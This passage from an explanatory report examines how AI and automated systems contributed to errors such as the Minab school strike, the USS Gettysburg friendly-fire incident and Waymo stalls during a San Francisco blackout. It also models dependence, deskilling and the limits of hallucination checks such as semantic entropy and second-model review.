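Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that current and former officials believe the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That judgement covers many operations, and the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were less sure that a review would have raised questions in the case of Minab. A review team would probably have found the Minab school if it had mapped schools from current sources, but might have missed it if it had relied on the targeting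 database.

### What the investigations have made public

The Pentagon has not released its findings. Within days of the strike, a preliminary internal inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible, as Reuters first reported on 5 March. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still describes it as under way.

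Congress has tried several times to obtain the report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In July Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers had drafted provisions to force its release.

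Officials had still not named the causes of the strike on 22 November, after the elections, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that relays The Atlantic. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the strike on the school and in another attack the same day. The mission said that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights, according to Zee News'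 *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The UN finding treats an old record as something the attacker had a duty to check. Responding to politicians who call the strike a mistake, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, similarly argues that mistakes in choosing the target do not excuse the attacker from responsibility. It adds that failing to keep lists of protected sites up to date could itself violate the laws of war.

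### The dispute over whether AI was to blame

Former military officials told the news site Semafor in March that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had compiled the stale data that Maven received. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that investigators were then considering human error, an AI-assisted targeting system, or both, though officials thought the AI system an unlikely cause. Six months later, the officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence, haste and the staff cuts.

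These positions conflict less than they appear to. The former officials were explaining where the false fact came from, and nobody has offered evidence that software invented it. The investigators were also explaining why nobody caught it. People can introduce an error into a database and then leave it unchecked because they think a program is checking the data.

Palantir, which makes Maven, denied responsibility for the software's input data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said that nothing shows its product caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but added that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's statement is therefore a good answer to the charge that Maven malfunctioned, but a weaker one to the charge that officers relied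 on it for something it didn't do, since a company can foresee some misunderstandings and warn against them. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in target intelligence, which shows that such a check is feasible but not that its absence caused the strike.

Central Command has not publicly explained its use of the software at Minab. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that AI helps staff process large amounts of information while humans keep final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The same article adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. But final authority is a weak safeguard when the person who holds it has little time and no information beyond the record under review.

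According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, Cooper also told Congress in May that the school was "located on an active" Revolutionary Guard cruise missile base. If so, the record of the wider site was partly right. That would not explain the strike on the school building. Walls had separated the building from the base for about nine years, and the UN mission found that it was the intended point of impact. That finding also counts against the explanation that Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, gave Military Times. He thought the main problem was the school's closeness to a military object, but he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

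It is unclear whether Central Command's staff would have checked the site if they had not had Maven. They reportedly believed that the software would flag stale data, which suggests that some of them might have looked harder without it. But the record had gone uncorrected for years before the Pentagon made Maven central to its operations, and fatal targeting errors also predate that change. In August 2021, for example, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

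The evidence that a stale record was a cause is strong, because satellite images show the change and officials have repeatedly blamed outdated intelligence. The evidence that overreliance on AI contributed is weaker but substantial. It comes from several anonymous people with direct knowledge of the investigation, who said they could not share everything. If published, the report could show how many officers expected Maven to catch the error and whether anyone skipped a check as a result.

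### What would have stopped each error

After such cases, people most often propose a better model, a better database or more time. The table applies each to the steps where someone could have stopped the error.

| Step | Better model | Better database | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship: chatbot identifies the cargo | Probably, unless a source was false | Only if a source was false or missing | Yes, if the analyst reread the sources |
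| Ship: AI writes the standard report | No | No | Only if the analyst used it to check or label the claim |
| Ship: forces prepare to board | No | Perhaps, if the report linked to its sources | Yes, a late check stopped them |
| Minab: old classification stays in place | Only if it compared records with new images | Yes | No, staff had years |
| Minab: 2019 note stays in a separate system | No | Yes | No |
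| Minab: site becomes a recommended target | Only if it checked the age of records | Yes | Only if someone looked at recent images |

A better language model would have helped most at the start of the ship case and might not have helped at all at Minab. Even a model that never hallucinated would have ranked the Minab site highly if its input described the site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. At the formatting step, a better model could even do harm, because more fluent writing makes a wrong finding look more like the work of a careful analyst.

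The most direct remedy for Minab was to connect the 2019 note to the targeting record. This is difficult because analysts write many remarks, some trivial or mistaken, and a database that displayed them all beside the targets would cause alert fatigue. Someone would have to decide which remarks should suspend a target until a person resolves them. That decision is easy for a note that a military site may have become a school, but it might be harder for a note about a new wall.

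More time helps only when people use it to look at something new. The classification went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry, though a few minutes with the 2018 image might have been enough to catch the error. A fresh 30-minute review of each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. That is a small effort for a military preparing a major air campaign, but it was far too much for the one person left on Central Command's civilian harm team.

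The claim about the ship was also more likely to be questioned before anyone acted on it than the entry for Minab. A claim that a Chinese vessel was carrying nuclear components was alarming and rare, and acting on it risked a confrontation with a major power, so senior people had good reason to ask how anyone knew. Boarding a ship also takes time, and the force could turn back until the last moment. The entry for Minab was one of more than a thousand and described an ordinary military target, so nothing in it gave people a reason to check it again.

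## Unreliable connections and dependence on the system

The false claims about the ship and the school reached people through software that was running normally. Software can also do harm when it stops, loses its connection or keeps running on old data. The damage depends on whether users notice and how well they can do the job without the software.

### How connections fail

A hospital tablet or a ship's console often depends on a chain of radios, cables, satellites and distant servers. A break anywhere in the chain can cut people off from the system, and they don't always notice the break.

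| Failure | What happens | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | No data gets through, for example because a mobile mast has no power | Usually visible, but silent if the screen keeps showing the last data it received |
| Slow or intermittent connection | Some messages arrive late or never | Partly silent, because a screen that mixes new and old entries looks normal |
| Jamming | A hostile transmitter drowns the signal in noise | Usually visible as a loss of signal, though it can look like a broken radio |
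| Falsified signal (spoofing) | A transmitter imitates the real signal, so a navigation receiver calculates a false position | Often silent, because reception seems good |
| Failed cloud service | The network works, but the provider's servers don't respond properly | Visible if the whole service is down, often silent if only one part, such as search, has failed |

Designers can make some of these failures easier to see. A device can send a short test message every few seconds and warn the user if no reply comes back, and a map can grey out any vehicle that has not reported for two minutes. Neither measure catches a falsified signal, which arrives on time and in the right format. The device needs a second source to detect one, and the attacker must not control that source. Motion sensors that track how far a vehicle has travelled are one example.

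### Cloud, local and hybrid systems

A cloud model runs on a provider's servers, and the user's device only sends questions and displays answers. If the connection fails, the user has only whatever the device saved earlier. A local model runs on the device or on a computer in the same building or vehicle. It can still answer without a connection, but it can't search the web, query a remote database or receive updates.

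A hybrid system might send routine questions to a small model on a tablet and harder ones to a large model in the cloud. When the connection drops, the small model has to answer everything. If the screen looks the same, a nurse may keep trusting the answers as though they came from the large model.

A failed search tool is harder to notice than an unavailable model, because the model can still write a complete answer from what it learned in training. That answer is more likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about twice as often on HalluHard without web search as with it. A system that loses access to its sources should at least tell the user, and it should decline to answer questions about current conditions.

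Saved copies of data, known as cached data, go stale at a rate that planners can estimate. Suppose the status of each bridge in a region changes at random λ times an hour on average, and any change makes the saved status wrong. The chance that a saved status is still right t hours after the connection fails is

P(still right) = e^(−λt)

If a bridge's status changes once a day on average, λ is 1/24 per hour. A saved status is still right 88 percent of the time after 3 hours and 61 percent after 12. A convoy that has to cross five bridges needs all five records to be right, and the chance of that falls to about 54 percent after 3 hours and 8 percent after 12. Records of things that seldom change, such as drug interactions or floor plans, stay usable far longer, so each kind of record needs its own expiry time.

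### The price of a local model

Running a model locally protects it from a network failure, but the model has to fit on the hardware. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, needs 16 gigabytes of memory. Developers can compress it to 4 gigabytes by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which makes it small enough for a good tablet. A model with a trillion parameters would still need 500 gigabytes after the same compression. Rounding can also make answers worse, and the effect varies by task, so a buyer has to test the compressed version rather than rely on results for the original.

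Memory also limits speed. In the simplest design, the processor reads every parameter once for each token it produces, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / size of the model

A tablet that reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory can produce at most 25 tokens a second with the compressed 4-gigabyte model and about 6 with the 16-gigabyte one. A thousand tokens of reasoning would take at least 40 seconds on the compressed model, and would drain the battery and heat the device.

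Smaller models also store fewer facts. On HalluHard without search, GPT-5-nano hallucinated more often than the full GPT-5. Both run in the cloud, so the gap reflects the model and not the connection. A burst of requests can also overload local hardware. When the load test on Qwen3-8B sent one to a single processor, almost none of the answers that used reasoning were usable, though short answers still met the deadline.

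These results support using small local models for narrow jobs with short answers, such as sorting calls into categories. In Princeton's reliability tests, small models were often as consistent as large ones. Small models are a poor substitute for a large model when someone needs an unusual fact or a long chain of reasoning, unless the relevant documents are stored on the device.

Local models are slower to update as well. Over a field radio that carries one megabit a second, a new 4-gigabyte model takes about nine hours to arrive, and units may get conflicting answers until all of them have it. A one-megabyte list of closed bridges takes eight seconds. Facts that change often should therefore be kept in a document that the model reads rather than trained into the model.

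### Onboard guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers accept some of these drawbacks because jamming is a daily problem at the front. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone through a radio link that carries video back and commands out. The link is often weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and hostile jammers are close. With onboard guidance, the pilot marks a target in the video while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks it through the camera and steers towards it without the pilot.

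The job suits a small local system because following a shape in an image takes no stored facts or long reasoning. But if the link fails after the pilot has marked the target, the pilot can no longer call off the attack or see a family car pull up beside the target. The software may also lose the target behind trees and follow something else. Onboard guidance also doesn't help much when the camera can't make out the target, as with the camouflaged targets that Ihor Matviyuk described.

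Another way to counter jamming keeps the pilot in control. Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, but it adds weight and can snag or break.

### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The ship used Aegis, a conventional combat system that combines sensor data and controls weapons. Aegis is not generative AI, and the case involved no hallucination, but it is relevant because the crew relied on two automatic aids to recognise friendly aircraft and wrongly believed that both were working.

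One aid was Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each aircraft on the network automatically sends its position and identity, so it appears on other units' screens. The other was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a coded radio query and friendly aircraft reply automatically.

Air Force Times reconstructs the evening from the Navy's 152-page investigation. The carrier launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen at about 5 p.m. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m. The Gettysburg fired at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., more than two hours after the link returned, so the outage alone does not explain the shots. But Link 16 had worked poorly for weeks, and the ship had lost it repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.

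The IFF system was in worse condition. It failed intermittently and sometimes displayed stale data, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators were unaware of the malfunction. An intermittent fault is easy to miss at a handover because the equipment may appear to be working when the next operator takes over.

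Operators labelled the jets "unknown", and the first was then misidentified as a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two crew members saw the Gettysburg's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. Rescuers later pulled them from the water. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

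A crew that wrongly believes its IFF system is working can mistake a missing reply for evidence of an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a working system correctly marks 98 percent of friendly aircraft and that a hostile missile never replies. A missing reply is then 50 times more likely from a missile than from a friendly aircraft, and it should raise a 5 percent suspicion of attack to about 72 percent. If the system is broken, friendly aircraft and missiles look the same, and the suspicion should stay at 5 percent. The crew therefore needs to know whether the system is working before it can interpret the display. A quick test is to check whether the system marks a known friendly aircraft as friendly.

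The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and The Washington Times reports that multiple data points should have shown the jets to be friendly. However, other sources of information were weaker than usual because the ship had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and the radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

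The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and doesn't mention the equipment. TWZ reports that the investigation itself lists the IFF and Link 16 defects, and a Navy officer said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

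The two explanations are compatible, because the faulty equipment took away evidence that a better-prepared crew might have noticed was missing. The Gettysburg had operated with its strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so its crew had little chance to learn what a normal picture of the group's aircraft looked like.

### The San Francisco power cut

A year later, on 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road.

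The cars' driving software runs on board and treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In doubtful cases, though, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the reply. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but their requests came in faster than staff could answer them. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the surge came at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

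Waymo employs 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That can be more than enough when cars need help at different times. Waymo operated 829 cars in the affected area at some point that day. Suppose all of them are on the road at once, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car asks for help once an hour, seven operators can keep up. If each car meets a doubtful signal and asks for help every five minutes, Waymo needs 83 operators, more than its entire remote staff.

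The connection may also have been part of the problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that a Waymo spokesperson also cited the effect on local connectivity. The company's later filing, however, attributes the slow replies to the volume of requests. A car waits at a junction the same way in either case, so we can't tell from the stops alone how much each cause contributed.

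Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area between noon and 11 p.m. KQED mistook stops for vehicles and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the cars resolved over 96 percent of them by driving on.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a unit on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The city cautions that it can't tell from its records how much of the harm came from the cars and how much from the power cut.

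Waymo's fallback of waiting for confirmation made sense for a single car. Waiting is safer than driving into a junction on a doubtful reading, provided that the reply comes quickly. But if hundreds of cars wait at once, they can block the streets that ambulances need.

Waymo can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they needn't contact remote staff at dark traffic signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue for remote staff, but if the mobile network fails before the instruction reaches the cars, they would need an onboard rule, such as treating several dark signals in a row as a blackout. An earthquake would be a much harder test. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts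 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle one.

### Measuring dependence

Dependence on a system is how much worse people perform when they lose access to it, regardless of how often they use it. A radiologist who consults software on every scan but reads scans equally well without it doesn't depend on it. A nurse who uses a dosing program twice a year for a rare antidote may depend on it completely.

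Let a be availability, the share of the moments of need in which the system can be used. Let s_AI be the share of cases that people get right with the system, and s_alone the share they get right without it once they have grown used to having it. Their overall success rate is

a · s_AI + (1 − a) · s_alone

and dependence is s_AI − s_alone. If they got s_before right before the system arrived, adopting it pays only when the overall rate exceeds s_before, which means

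a > (s_before − s_alone) / (s_AI − s_alone)

Suppose a clinic's staff got 85 percent of cases right before adopting a system. They now get 95 percent right with it, but only 70 percent without it because their skills have faded. Their dependence, the difference in accuracy with and without the system, is 25 percentage points. Adoption improves their overall accuracy if the system is available for more than 0.15/0.25, or 60 percent, of cases.

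That result assumes that staff notice each outage and switch to their own judgement. If they unknowingly follow a failed system, perhaps because it displays yesterday's results, they may do worse than they would alone. If they then get half of the cases right, replacing 0.70 with 0.50 raises the threshold to 0.35/0.45, or about 78 percent.

| During outages | Cases right | Availability needed |
|---|---|---|
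| Staff notice and have kept their skills | 85% | Any above zero |
| Staff notice, but their skills have faded | 70% | More than 60% |
| Staff notice half of the outages | 60% | More than 71% |
| Staff never notice | 50% | More than 78% |

Many commercial services are available far more than 78 percent of the time, so adoption is usually beneficial in the model. But Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software was down for about a quarter of the emergency calls during its live trial. At 75 percent availability, the imaginary clinic would benefit from adoption if its staff noticed every outage, but be worse off if they noticed none.

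The model leaves out the time people need to realise what has happened, find the paper forms and work out which tasks the system had already finished. It also treats all cases as equally important, which matters most when outages and emergencies happen at the same time.

### When outages coincide with emergencies

Suppliers usually report uptime, the share of hours in which a service runs. But outages can coincide with high demand, because an event such as an earthquake can cut the power, disable the network and fill the emergency department. A service with 99 percent uptime can therefore be unavailable for far more than 1 percent of urgent cases.

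To correct for this, let u be uptime and m the amount at stake in an hour of outage compared with an ordinary hour, counting both the number of cases and their severity. The availability to use in the model is then

a = u / (u + (1 − u) · m)

The power cut in San Francisco raised the fire department's calls in 24 hours from an average of 507 to 801, an increase of 58 percent, and raised 911 calls by about 40 percent. With 99 percent uptime and m at 1.58, the corrected availability is 98.4 percent, so a rise in calls of that size barely changes the case for adoption.

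A disaster could change this. If an outage coincides with ten times as many cases, each with ten times as much at stake, m is 100 and availability falls to just under 50 percent. This is below the 60 percent threshold, even though the system still runs for 99 hours in every hundred. With the clinic's figures, adoption does more harm than good if m exceeds 66, or 28 if staff never notice the outages.

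Ordinary records seldom contain enough disasters to measure m, so planners have to estimate it from scenarios. They can also estimate how staff would perform on the worst night alone. If the system works for only half of the cases that night, and staff notice when it fails, staff will get 82.5 percent of cases right, compared with 85 percent if the clinic had never adopted the system.

### Whether skills fade

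The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to take over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because something unusual has gone wrong, but has had less practice than someone who does the job by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have to step in least often.

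Aviation research offers partial support. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off the automation in stages. Pilots who used automation had kept their skill at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft reasonably well, but their mental skills had held up less well. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the weaker skills included keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that the more worrying problems appeared when pilots had to build and update a picture of its position in their heads.

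The experiment had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much of their weakness was due to decline. The pattern still matters for AI systems that summarise and interpret, because these systems mostly take over the work of building a picture of the situation, which the pilots found hard to resume.

The most-discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. The software was on some days and off others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which doctors found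 at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points with a range of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Skill loss is one explanation, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the groups probably differed in other ways. She also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of the looking. A tired doctor with a fuller list may look less carefully without losing any skill.

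The speed of the drop is another reason for doubt. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested they might have changed their habits instead. The distinction matters little to a patient examined on a day without AI, but a habit may be easier to restore than a skill.

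In the later period of the study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. This result is difficult to interpret. Either the doctors' own performance had dropped by more than the software could make up, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the patients differed, AI did not cause all of the 6-point fall. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination did not change.

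A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of patients before using the software, 31.5 percent while using it and 30.0 percent afterwards. Only the less experienced doctors detected more polyps with AI. The trial could have missed a loss of skill, because some doctors did few examinations in the last phase and the less experienced ones had gained well over a year of practice by then.

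The trials differed in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. An unexpected outage is closer to the Polish situation, since staff had the system the day before and expect it back the next day, so they would not have weeks to readjust.

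*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the medical studies don't establish how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts. The clinic's fall from 85 to 70 percent is therefore an assumption to test locally, not an established typical result. A hospital can measure its own change by having staff work through a sample of cases without the system, once before adopting it and again a few months later.

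### Practising without the system

If disuse weakens a skill, practice should preserve it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator.

The Polish study complicates this reply, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, and their detection rate fell anyway. If the fall reflects a real change in how they worked, regular practice did not prevent it, but different patients and fuller schedules may have caused it instead, in which case the study has little bearing on practice. Casner's results suggest that the kind of practice matters too. Steering by hand won't exercise a pilot's ability to track position if the map display stays on, and retyping an AI-written summary won't teach an officer to write one from raw reports.

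Practice on live cases also has a price, because people do worse without the system. Suppose the clinic's staff handle 5 percent of cases unaided while the system is available, and this keeps their unaided success rate at 80 percent instead of 70. Each outage case gains 10 percentage points. Averaged over all the cases that arise while the system is running, the practice costs 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.80), or 0.75 of a point. It pays when

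0.10 · (1 − a) > 0.0075 · a

which means when availability is below about 93 percent. With a more dependable system, the clinic loses more cases to practice than it saves in outages, unless outages tend to coincide with emergencies.

Simulated cases avoid this harm to patients. Staff can also work through a real case unaided and then consult the system before they act, which takes longer but keeps the benefit of its advice. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. Drills can still cover known faults, including silent ones. For example, an instructor can freeze the data on a screen without warning and time how long the crew takes to notice.

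## Checks that can catch an error before action

When a system runs normally but gives a wrong answer, catching the error before anyone acts takes a separate check, because drills only prepare people for outages. Every check misses some kinds of error. The times in the table are rough estimates for a system that isn't overloaded.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
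| Answering from retrieved documents | Prevents many inventions about matters the documents cover | Stale or false documents | Seconds |
| Comparing repeated answers | Answers that change from run to run | Errors the model repeats | Seconds |
| Second model | Errors peculiar to the first model | Errors both models make | Seconds to a minute |
| Source and date labels | Old records, and several reports with one origin | False claims from a recent source | Instant to display, minutes to follow up |
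| Comparison with an independent database | Records that conflict | Errors in both databases, and things neither lists | Seconds, plus time to resolve conflicts |
| Person examining the original evidence | Many errors of every kind | False evidence, and details a hurried person overlooks | Minutes to hours |

### Retrieved documents and old records

A model that receives this morning's road report is less likely to invent the state of a bridge. It may still cite the report for something the report doesn't contain, as the HalluHard results showed. Software or a reader therefore has to compare each claim with the passage cited for it.

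Neither step helps if the passage is out of date. If the model reports a passage faithfully with probability f, and the passage is still correct with probability c, the answer is right with probability f · c, ignoring misreports that happen to be right. When c is 0.70, raising f from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the share of right answers from 63 to 69 percent, and a model that always reported the passage faithfully would reach only 70 percent.

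Retrieval can also make an error from an outdated record harder to notice, because the answer cites a real source. A better search program helps only if it can reach a newer record. At Minab, a search of the targeting database alone would not have found the analyst's 2019 note. When a search finds two conflicting records, the software should show both with their dates instead of letting the model choose one.

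### Comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact well tends to give the same answer each time it is asked, while a model that is guessing often gives different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, uses this difference to detect guesses. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, sets out the steps of the method.

The software first asks the model the same question K times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A second, smaller model then judges whether each answer follows from each of the others. Two answers that follow from each other go into the same cluster, so "twelve tonnes" and "12 t" count as one answer. If cluster k holds a share pₖ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

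H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

and dividing H by ln K gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose ten answers about a bridge's weight limit include six that give 12 tonnes, three that give 20 and one that gives 8. Then the semantic entropy, H, is about 0.90 and the score is 0.39. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags any answer with a higher score. "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" (2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about four times out of five.

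If all ten answers give 12 tonnes, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and H is zero. H would still be zero if the bridge could carry only 5 tonnes, because the formula doesn't include the true limit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) likewise describes semantic entropy as a function of the model's output distribution alone.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal an error only if the answers differ. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability q on each run, it gives that answer on all K runs with probability qᴷ. Over ten runs, this is 0.6 percent for a guess with a q of 0.6, and 60 percent when q is 0.95. When q is 1, repetition never reveals the error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12 percent of hallucinations by Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, were identical in all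 ten runs. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which may expose more guesses but not falsehoods that the model has firmly learned.

Comparing answers across repeated runs can miss an error that comes from a stale document. If all ten runs read the same outdated record, they agree on the same wrong answer, so adding retrieval can lower the entropy of a wrong answer.

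Ten runs in parallel take about as long as the slowest one, but they multiply the load on the server, which is a serious drawback when many people need it at once. Comparing every pair of ten answers in both directions adds 90 short judgements. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation, in which a small program called a probe estimates the uncertainty from the model's internal state. Many commercial providers don't give access to that state. A probe that learns to predict semantic entropy will also tend to miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

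### What a second check adds

The value of a second check depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Let X be 1 when the first check misses an error and 0 when it catches it, and let Y be the same for the second. If each misses a share m of errors, the correlation between their misses is

ρ = (E[XY] − m²) / (m(1 − m))

where E[XY] is the chance that both miss. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

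If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors (m = 0.1) and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1 percent of errors get past both. If their misses are correlated with ρ = 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The second check then misses 55 percent of the errors that the first one missed, instead of 10 percent.

One reason for such a correlation is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness or a source. Suppose 5 percent of errors come from a database that every check trusts, so no check can detect them, and each check independently misses 5 percent of the rest. The share of errors that get past k checks is

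0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05ᵏ

One check misses 9.75 percent of errors, two miss 5.24 percent and three miss 5.01 percent. Adding checks will never bring the miss rate below 5 percent unless one of them uses a different source.

Adding a weak check for a neglected kind of error can catch more errors than adding a strong check for a kind already covered. Suppose that of 100 errors, 60 are inventions and 40 come from stale records, and that comparing repeated answers catches 80 percent of the inventions but none of the stale-record errors, so 52 errors are missed. Adding a second model that independently catches 80 percent of inventions would reduce the missed errors to about 42. Adding a date check that catches only half of the stale-record errors would instead reduce them to 32.

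Every added check also brings false alarms. If either of two independent checks can halt an action, and each wrongly flags 10 percent of sound actions, together they halt 19 percent of them. That rate may be acceptable for launching a missile strike but not for dispatching an ambulance.

### How far models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second model less useful as a checker. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.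 When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as right if it had made the same mistake itself.

The problem has persisted in later tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. A vote can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. Disagreement is also a useful warning, because at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A lawyer who reviewed every question on which the 15 models disagreed would miss a unanimous wrong answer on at most 1.6 percent of all questions, but might have a great many to review.

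Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With k models and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

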